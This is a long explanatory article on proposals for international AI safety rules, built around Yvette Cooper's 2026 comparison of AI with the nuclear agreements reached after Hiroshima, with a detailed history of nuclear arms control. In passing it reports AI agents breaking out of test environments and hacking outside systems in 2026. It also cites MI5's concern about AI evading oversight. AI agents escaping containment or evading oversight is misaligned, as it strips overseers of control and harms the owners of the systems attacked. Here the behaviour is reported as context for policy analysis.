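# International agreement on AI safety rules before a disaster: the Hiroshima comparison and the US-China problem

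## The call to agree AI safety rules before a disaster

International agreement on AI safety means that governments accept common rules for how companies and states build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Governments have discussed such rules at summits since 2023 and signed several declarations, but none requires the United States or China, the dominant powers in the field, to run a particular test or respect a particular limit. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, urged both countries to agree on safety principles and standards before a catastrophe drove them to it. She compared AI with nuclear technology, writing that governments reached agreement on the latter only after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

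### Cooper's argument

Cooper made her case on 6 July in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the London think tank Chatham House. The essay is only partly about AI. It opens with war in Europe, energy prices and smuggling gangs, and lists technological change as one of several pressures on Britain, alongside geopolitical instability, economic coercion and climate damage. She gave AI more weight in an interview with the Guardian a day earlier. According to GMX's *Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper warns AI poses 'Hiroshima' threat without global rules*, she expected AI to become "the dominant foreign policy issue" of the next two years.

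Cooper wrote that agreement on nuclear technology "came only after the world saw the terrifying power" of the bomb, in a passage the Malaysian news agency Bernama carried in *UK's Cooper* (2026). Governments then asked what would happen if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and they made agreements that let countries develop nuclear power while containing nuclear weapons. She credited Britain with helping to build that consensus. "But there are no such agreements between global powers on AI," she added.

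Cooper thought the gap was urgent because AI may become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade", a phrase from the advance extracts in The Star's *AI poses biggest security challenge of decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). She described to the Guardian the dangers of state-backed criminal groups, extremists and terrorists using the technology against others. A United Nations panel on AI had also just said that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to "catastrophic outcomes". The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI-powered cyberattacks could be months away.

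Cooper therefore wrote that Britain should use its "convening power". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*, she urged the United States, China and other leading AI countries to build a consensus on safety principles before a crisis. As evidence that Britain could bring them together, she cited the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. She also argued that countries could enjoy the technology's benefits only with enough international consensus on guardrails.

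If nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima, then governments in Cooper's precedent failed to do what she now asks of them. The precedent is a warning about delay, but not an example of rivals who agreed in time. To argue that governments can do so now, she would need an earlier success, in nuclear history or elsewhere, or a reason to think that they can see this danger more clearly than they saw the last one.

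Four months before Cooper's essay, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) put forward the "difficult truth" that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. That forecast is compatible with Cooper's plea for governments to act sooner. In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash called the think tank's forecast too optimistic. He argued that even a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima might not unite governments, because companies compete for profit and the United States and China compete for power. If he is right, Cooper's appeal is less likely to succeed, but governments also lose their best excuse for delay, which is that a disaster would bring about agreement anyway.

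### What she left open

In the passages that the press reported, Cooper did not list any principles, say who would enforce them, or name a forum for negotiations. Turner's preview for the technology site Digit, *UK Gov Steps Up Action on AI Security Risks*, suggested a firmer plan. Turner quoted a draft speech and wrote that Cooper would call companies' voluntary commitments insufficient and seek binding international guardrails, with more rigorous testing of models before release. The reports of the essay by Bernama, GMX and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East contain no such demands, so the safer reading is that she asked for consensus on principles and standards and left their legal force undecided.

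"We should no longer expect the US to play the role it once did," Cooper wrote in a passage about European security that GMX quoted. The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* identifies a problem for her proposal: shared AI rules are hardest to agree when the United States is pulling back from the world. This is only partly right, because a government can stop guaranteeing other countries' security and still sign an agreement that protects its own. But Britain can no longer assume that Washington will lead the effort or press others to join.

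Cooper was writing as a minister in an outgoing government, because Keir Starmer had resigned as prime minister on 22 June (Chatham House, *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy*, 2026). The Next Web read her essay partly as a sign of ambition. On 20 July, before she could pursue the proposal, a reshuffle moved her to the health department and made Ed Miliband foreign secretary (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). On 30 November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for urgent international agreement on AI safety. He promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) said the plan needs the United States and China on board, the same condition Cooper had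 started from.

### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

In May 2023 the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. The same month Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of such a body that June. Others in the industry doubted that existing kinds of institution would suit AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, and the political scientist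 Ian Bremmer wrote in *The AI power paradox* that "AI cannot be governed like any previous technology".

These people were comparing different things. The 2023 statement was about how bad the outcome could be. So was a later commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, in which a retiring member of the House of Lords called superintelligent AI a threat "analogous in scale to that of nuclear war". Altman's proposal was about which institution to build, and Cooper's comparison is about timing. An opinion article in the Financial Times, *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the same months Cooper discusses, noting that the US government proposed UN control of nuclear resources less than a year after the bombings. A reader can accept Cooper's point about delay and still think an AI inspectorate would be unworkable.

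### Principles, standards and the risks they address

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was one in 2026. The Star noted that the company at first limited the model's release because it feared people would use it to find weaknesses in computer systems. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next, so an agreement that named particular models would soon leave out the ones that mattered.

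Cooper asked for both principles and standards. A principle is a broad commitment that does not say how to measure compliance, such as Burnham's statement in November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Two governments can sign that principle while disagreeing about everything in a test of it. A standard is a specific requirement or test that a developer or country can be shown to have met or missed. To turn Burnham's principle into a standard, negotiators might require a developer to demonstrate, in a set test, that its staff can halt a running model even when the model has the means to resist.

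A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, though its text can be as vague as any principle. A standard can be exact even when it is wholly voluntary. States need not begin with a treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from a security-policy centre in Geneva, cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as fields in which states started with narrow, practical measures and built the larger framework later.

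The rules could guard against two broad kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person or state uses a working AI system to cause harm. In *Managing AI Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned that AI could enable "large-scale criminal or terrorist activities". Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, whatever its makers intended. Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, said in October 2025 that his agency had to consider "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (The Independent, *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*, 2025). Small cases of loss of control have since occurred. Garton Ash recounted that in mid-2026 AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out of their test environments and hacked into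 outside systems.

To prevent misuse, a government can restrict who gets a model and what the model will help them do. Loss of control can begin while the developer is still working on a model, before any customer has access, so rules to prevent it must cover developers before public release. In July, Cooper spoke mostly about misuse, using phrases such as "malign actors" and "wrong hands". By November, the emphasis in London had shifted towards loss of control. In the exchange that the MP Liam Byrne published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Byrne asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by citing a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute had told him that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models. It said it was "highly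 uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

"Superintelligence" usually means an AI far more capable than people, and the RUSI commentary used it for systems "vastly more capable than humans across every domain". But since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its official name for all artificial intelligence. The executive order that introduced the name did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November. US officials could therefore read a clause on "super intelligence" as covering every chatbot, even if British drafters meant only systems that nobody has yet built.

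### The summits since Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration, which recognised serious risks from frontier models and promised cooperation. The summit's main diplomatic achievement is still that both the United States and China signed. Its most durable results were practical. Britain set up the testing body now called the AI Security Institute, which in 2026 was the only such body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The institute also brought together more than 100 AI experts, whose risk assessments governments can read whether or not they agree on policy.

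The promises became more specific at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, pledged to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and most of the largest Western developers later published safety frameworks. Twenty-seven governments and the European Union, but not China, agreed to work on shared risk thresholds in time for the next summit.

That next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no such thresholds. The organisers had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the politics had shifted towards speeding up AI. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a participant recalled that the AI safety community had expected governments to respect the process begun at Bletchley, but "they were wrong". About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and so did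 Britain. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while a writer for The Geopolitics thought Britain was following President Trump in putting adoption ahead of safety. Cooper was home secretary in the government that refused to sign, seventeen months before she appealed for consensus. The statement did say little about safety, which gives some support to the government's stated reason.

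India held the fourth summit, now called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. It was the second general text on AI that both countries had endorsed, after the Bletchley declaration. The more specific commitments, made in Seoul, came from companies and a group of governments that did not include China.

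The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, launched the "Hiroshima Process" on AI at its May 2023 summit, which Japan hosted in Hiroshima. The process takes its name from the host city and is unrelated to Cooper's comparison. It led that October to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. China is not in the G7 and took no part in writing the code.

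## Did nuclear rules come only after Hiroshima?

Cooper was right about the order of events. Governments had no international rules on atomic weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and they agreed on many in later decades. But she took this order as evidence that the bombing led to the rules, which is much less clear. Twelve years passed before governments set up an international nuclear agency, and almost twenty-five before a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich called it "too simple" to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the weapons spreading. Several scientists had asked for controls before the bombing, one of them ten years earlier.

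### Attempts before August 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about atomic energy in 1933, before anyone knew how to release it. He saw that if an atom struck by one particle emitted two, the process could repeat in an enormously powerful chain reaction. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. According to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history of the episode, leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought the chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time.

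By March 1939 the danger was more concrete, because physicists knew that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and teams in New York and Paris had each found that the split releases more neutrons. Szilard and several colleagues proposed delaying publication. Authors would still submit papers to journals, which would record who had discovered what first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers. But Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris team, refused in early April.

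Joliot had several reasons, according to Weart. He believed in open science and expected nuclear power long before nuclear bombs. If he held back while others published, he could lose the credit and the money for further work. The invitation came from refugees on the edge of the Columbia University group. Joliot had heard nothing from Enrico Fermi, the group's leading nuclear physicist, whose first response to Szilard's plea for secrecy had been "Nuts!" Joliot also believed that the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported on neutrons from uranium in February. Szilard cabled him to explain that those neutrons were of a different, harmless kind, but Joliot published anyway. Scientists in Britain and Germany read his results and alerted their governments, and official research followed in both countries.

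Weart thought the scheme had come "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, since Fermi, Joliot and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone could keep such results from German experts for long. A narrower version worked a year later. In June 1940, as France collapsed, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones. Fermi had already reluctantly agreed to keep quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used to build a reactor. German scientists measured the same property wrongly, gave up on carbon and never obtained enough of the rare material they chose instead. Scientists therefore restrained themselves before any atomic disaster, but they did so in wartime to keep knowledge from an enemy, which is very different from agreeing on rules with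 one.

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned of the British and American bomb project, and began urging both governments to discuss control of the weapon with their wartime allies before anyone used it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he argued that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". By March 1945 he was proposing that every major industrial and military enterprise be open to international control, with a standing committee of experts to update the controls as the science changed.

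Winston Churchill was obviously irritated when he met Bohr in May 1944. Franklin Roosevelt was more encouraging in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and recorded their decision in a secret note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They wrote that the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb project, code-named "Tube Alloys", with a view to an international agreement "is not accepted". They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944), they were trying to keep nuclear weapons in American and British hands alone. Roosevelt did not show the note to his advisers. A history by the US Department of Energy recounts that Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, guessed the note's general content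 after talking to Roosevelt. Bush suspected that the two countries planned to keep the bomb to themselves and control the peace of the world.

The last attempt came in June 1945 from scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck. In *The "Franck Report"* (1945), they asked the US government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of many nations. They argued that other countries would hardly trust a government that secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then proposed to abolish it by agreement. They also suggested two ways an international board could control the weapon. It could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for bombs, though this would also rule out nuclear power, or it could allow unlimited production and account for every pound mined. Without an agreement, they expected the arms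 race to begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

A committee of senior officials decided on 21 June to use the bomb without warning. Its scientific advisers, who included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, had discussed Franck's proposal and thought no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. Neither group seriously considered the recommendations on international control, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

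Bohr and Franck's group predicted the arms race quite accurately, so a lack of foresight does not explain these failures. Szilard lacked the standing to bind other laboratories. Bohr had access to Roosevelt and Churchill, who could decide, but they preferred a monopoly. Secrecy was also an obstacle, because the allies could not negotiate with Moscow about a weapon they were hiding from it, even though Soviet spies had already penetrated the project. The bombing of Hiroshima removed that obstacle by making the weapon public, but the preference for national advantage remained.

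### The dates after Hiroshima

Diplomats moved quickly at first, but agreements that restrained any country took far longer. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945, and the Soviet Union joined them in December in proposing a United Nations commission. The General Assembly created the commission in its first resolution. The commission was to propose ways to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminate atomic weapons, and protect countries that complied from those that cheated.

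| Date | Event | Time after Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| January 1946 | UN General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission | Under 6 months |
| March 1946 | US advisers complete the Acheson-Lilienthal report | 7 months |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan | 10 months |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 4 years |
| December 1953 | President Eisenhower proposes "Atoms for Peace" | 8 years |
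| July 1957 | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) comes into being | 12 years |
| August 1963 | Three nuclear powers sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty | 18 years |
| July 1968 | Countries begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Almost 23 years |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force | Over 24 years |

### How the Baruch Plan failed

The American proposal began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a board of mainly technical advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written by the advisers (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed that an international authority own or run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry everywhere, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Countries would keep only the safer activities, under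 licence. This would have simplified inspection, because any dangerous plant under national control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch kept most of it and added punishments. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a different proposal. The two governments disagreed for three years, mainly about which steps should come first and who could block a punishment.

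Baruch wanted control before disarmament. His 1946 speech, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan*, proposed that governments first agree on the authority's powers and then hand over their activities in stages, with penalties ready for violators. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority full information on production only once that system was working. Gromyko wanted governments to first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and work out supervision and penalties afterwards.

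Each sequence would have left one side exposed. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States had already sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. Truman wrote to Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign officials to its mines and factories while the Americans kept their bombs and know-how.

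The United States would not say how long it would keep its atomic bombs. Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, found that the American position never went beyond a promise to dispose of the bombs once effective safeguards existed. Acheson's covering letter to the 1946 report had said that the plan did not require bomb-making to stop when the new authority opened. The United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll within weeks of Baruch's speech. By the second year of talks, the delegates could not agree on the meaning of "destruction". The Soviet text called for destroying weapons but did not say what would happen to the nuclear fuel inside them, which the Americans regarded as the real danger.

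The argument about punishment concerned the veto, which let each of five countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, block action by the UN Security Council. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto punishment for a violation of the atomic agreement. He calculated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Gromyko replied that the great powers had to act unanimously on all questions of peace and security. The Americans had wanted this rule too when they negotiated the UN Charter, because no US administration would let others order its troops into war.

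Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding sanctions. They regarded the plan as a warning system. If a government seized a plant, the others would see it happen and have perhaps a year to respond, by war if necessary. I think most readers of the record would agree that the groups had the stronger argument, since a UN vote could not have made it safe to punish a great power. According to Wu's study, the Americans also passed up an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviet Union suggested that the control body could make some decisions by majority vote. Pursuing this suggestion might have moved the discussion from the veto to the body's own powers.

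The commission endorsed the American approach on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which show that he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. But he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the papers do not show that he thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up his. The Financial Times article called the 1946 offer "unprecedented and noble" (Financial Times),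 but the offer let the United States keep its monopoly until a date of its own choosing, which gave an adversary reasonable grounds to distrust it.

### What produced the later agreements

The IAEA came from a more modest proposal. In December 1953 President Eisenhower suggested sharing civilian nuclear technology through an international agency that would guard against its military use. According to Röhrlich, he wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from its military uses and shape the postwar order. Lilienthal's advisers had wanted an international agency to own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The IAEA, which opened in 1957, did not own them and had no power over the American and Soviet arsenals. Governments adopted controls they could accept rather than the most secure ones available.

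Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, argued in the magazine Asterisk that sharing nuclear technology through trade under Atoms for Peace also helped more countries acquire plants that could make bomb fuel. From the 1950s, a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty had more immediate causes than Hiroshima. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and public fear of fallout grew. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began talks on a test ban in 1958. The talks stalled over underground tests, because the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers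 close to nuclear war. The following summer the negotiators avoided the inspection dispute by leaving out underground tests and banning only those that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. They finished the treaty in less than two weeks. Testing continued underground, and France and China refused to sign.

A forecast was a major reason for the NPT. Robichaud recalled that President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A secret Pentagon study had just named eight likely candidates. Washington and Moscow disagreed about most other issues, but neither wanted that many nuclear powers, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA checks. The recognised nuclear powers promised not to pass on the weapons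 and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline. All members could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. France and China didn't join until 1992, and several other countries with weapons programmes stayed out for many years. India, which never joined, tested what it called a peaceful device in 1974. Exporting countries responded with a list of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and some formed a group to restrict sensitive exports. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which was a treaty member. The IAEA then drew up stricter inspection rules, which about 140 countries have accepted. India's test and the discovery in Iraq led to stricter rules even though neither killed anyone. Each exposed a specific gap, and the governments most worried about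 it had the means to narrow it.

### Weapons, their spread and reactor safety

"Nuclear rules" in Cooper's argument covers agreements with different purposes. Some limit the weapons that nuclear powers may own or test. The first treaty to cap American and Soviet strategic forces came in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima, and by Robichaud's count the two countries together still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War. Other rules limit the spread of weapons to new countries, and these have been more successful. Nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, though Robichaud gives much of the credit to military alliances, sanctions and decisions by governments that the bomb was not worth having.

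Rules on accidents at civilian reactors have a separate history. The main conventions followed the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986. Within five months governments adopted one convention on notifying each other of accidents and another on emergency assistance. They adopted a general Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It requires members to report on the safety of their power plants and answer other members' questions, but carries no penalties.

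Chernobyl supports Cooper's argument better than Hiroshima does. The IAEA had been issuing voluntary safety standards since the 1970s, and a serious accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had not led governments to adopt a convention. After Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe, they adopted one within months. It helped that no government gained anything from another's reactor accident. Reporting a leak embarrassed a country but did not threaten its security, as disarming first might have.

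### Was disaster enough, and was it necessary?

Hiroshima was plainly not enough to produce agreement. It took 12 years to establish the IAEA and almost 25 to bring the NPT into force, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shock persuaded governments to cooperate. The most ambitious plan had in effect failed by early 1947, when memories of the bombing were still fresh. The bombing may even have made agreement harder. Everyone saw how dangerous the weapon was, but Stalin also saw what he lacked, and he began his crash programme that same month.

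The bombings did have a slower effect. Robichaud traces the taboo against using nuclear weapons to the details of suffering that gradually emerged from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and thinks the taboo strengthened the later norm against acquiring them. We can't know whether the NPT would have come without the bombings. The dates show at most that the bombings contributed to agreements that also needed a crisis, a forecast or a shared interest.

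It is easier to test whether a disaster is necessary, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that it isn't. The usual candidate is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bans its members from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or stationing them on the Moon, and they agreed to this before anyone had done so. But it is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because everyone already knew what nuclear weapons did, and an American test in space in 1962 had damaged several satellites. The superpowers also gave up little, since missiles on the ground and in submarines were more useful to them than weapons in orbit, and the treaty does not stop those missiles from passing through space.

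The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is stronger evidence that countries can agree on rules before a disaster. A protocol to a UN weapons convention bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States and China had both developed lasers that could do this, but no army had used them to blind soldiers on a large scale. Both countries later joined the ban. Campaigners could explain the harm without a catastrophe because people can easily imagine going blind. Armies also kept the lasers they valued most, including those for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

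The 1972 convention banning biological weapons shows that an early agreement can fail to restrain a country that signs it. The convention came after Japan had spread plague in China during the Second World War, but before any large use of the far more effective weapons that the Cold War powers had developed. The United States had already abandoned its programme. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which it could do because the convention provided for no inspectors.

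So a disaster is not necessary for agreement. But the clearest early success required its members to give up little, and in none of these examples did rivals give up a weapon that both considered decisive. Cooper's history does not show that Hiroshima made governments act, and the years after 1945 give little reason to expect an AI disaster to produce rules quickly.

### The nuclear rules in 2026

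Agreements can also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. After the six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that no such talks were under way. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

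China has resisted a three-way treaty with the US and Russia, partly because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The NPT remains in force with about 190 members, but its 2026 review conference ended without consensus, as the previous two had. Many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and the end of New START gave them another reason to complain.

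In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, as Blinova (2026) wrote in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They reaffirmed the principle, agreed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This principle does not limit how many warheads any country may hold.

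## Which nuclear lessons apply to AI

Each nuclear rule that worked depended on some fact about the technology or the governments involved, so before borrowing a rule, a drafter can check whether the same fact holds for AI. IAEA inspections, for example, work because a bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can measure both. AI capabilities have no equivalent, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), so an "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would lack the agency's means of verification.

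### Six questions for a drafter

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, list the scarce materials a bomb-maker needs as plutonium, tritium and uranium enriched above 90 per cent. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, which comes from advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that the supply chain for these chips is narrow. Nvidia dominates design, and one Taiwanese company dominates production, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. They still think chips are a poor substitute for uranium, because smugglers have reportedly taken many into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more from the same hardware. These problems show that chip controls are incomplete and will weaken, but not that they are worthless today. An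 agreement can attach duties to concentrations of chips above a set threshold if it also sets dates for revising that threshold and doesn't rely on chips alone.

AI also differs from early nuclear technology in who owns it. In the 1940s the US government kept nuclear technology almost entirely for military use, and it let businesses in during the 1950s because it feared falling behind, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Companies build frontier AI, and Chatham House notes that they control most of the data on what their models can do and how they fail. The governments that argued over the Baruch Plan owned the programmes they were discussing. Negotiators on AI can promise only what their governments can make companies do, so an agreement would have to commit each country to domestic rules, including one that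 requires developers to report to their own government.

Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. AI misuse is harder to see and, according to RSIS, could take place in any ordinary office. Training a frontier model is easier to spot because it takes a lot of hardware in one place, but outsiders cannot tell from the building what the model can do. Under an agreement, inspectors could therefore check from a distance whether data centres exist and how large they are. To check a model's abilities, they would need access to the model or to the developer's records or staff.

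Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen AI model can be copied, so returning it doesn't undo the theft. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. No government can recall these models once they are published. An agreement therefore has to require testing before release and cover security against theft.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, peaceful technology in return for giving up the bomb, as a possible model for AI. The treaty could separate permitted from forbidden uses fairly well. That is harder with AI, because the same model can help a programmer repair software or attack it. AI also has uses in almost every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Few governments would give up AI altogether, so an agreement would have to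 restrict particular abilities and uses. The sharing of benefits is easier to copy, because a developer can offer access to a model without handing it over. That might attract countries without frontier models, but it offers little to China, which builds its own.

Experts also disagree about the danger. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. A 2022 survey cited in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) found that over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Loss of control has since been observed on a small scale, in the 2026 break-outs by AI agents, but it is still unclear how bad it could get. Several scholars contrast this disagreement with the consensus after Hiroshima. People then agreed about what the bomb did, but governments still argued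 for three years about what to do. Negotiators can start with the harms both sides already recognize and set up a joint scientific assessment of the rest.

### The critics and their opponents

Critics of the nuclear comparison still want rules. Afina and Lewis suggest staged releases with audits and risk assessments, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an international scientific body like the UN's climate panel. Horowitz and Kahn prefer to upgrade existing institutions, and point to the agencies that set standards for civil aviation and telecommunications. They also argue that even one old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Non-proliferation is meant to stop countries from crossing a threshold, and on this view AI doesn't have one. They accept that superintelligence might create one by giving its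 inventor a lasting lead, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Their case is strongest against export restrictions. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which fails if its members have nothing to withhold. But as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes, states and groups of supplier countries, not the IAEA, control nuclear exports. Inspection and reporting could still be useful after a cartel had failed. The FDA alternative concentrates on products about to reach the market, so it could miss loss of control during development. The FDA also relies on the authority of a single government, which no international body would have.

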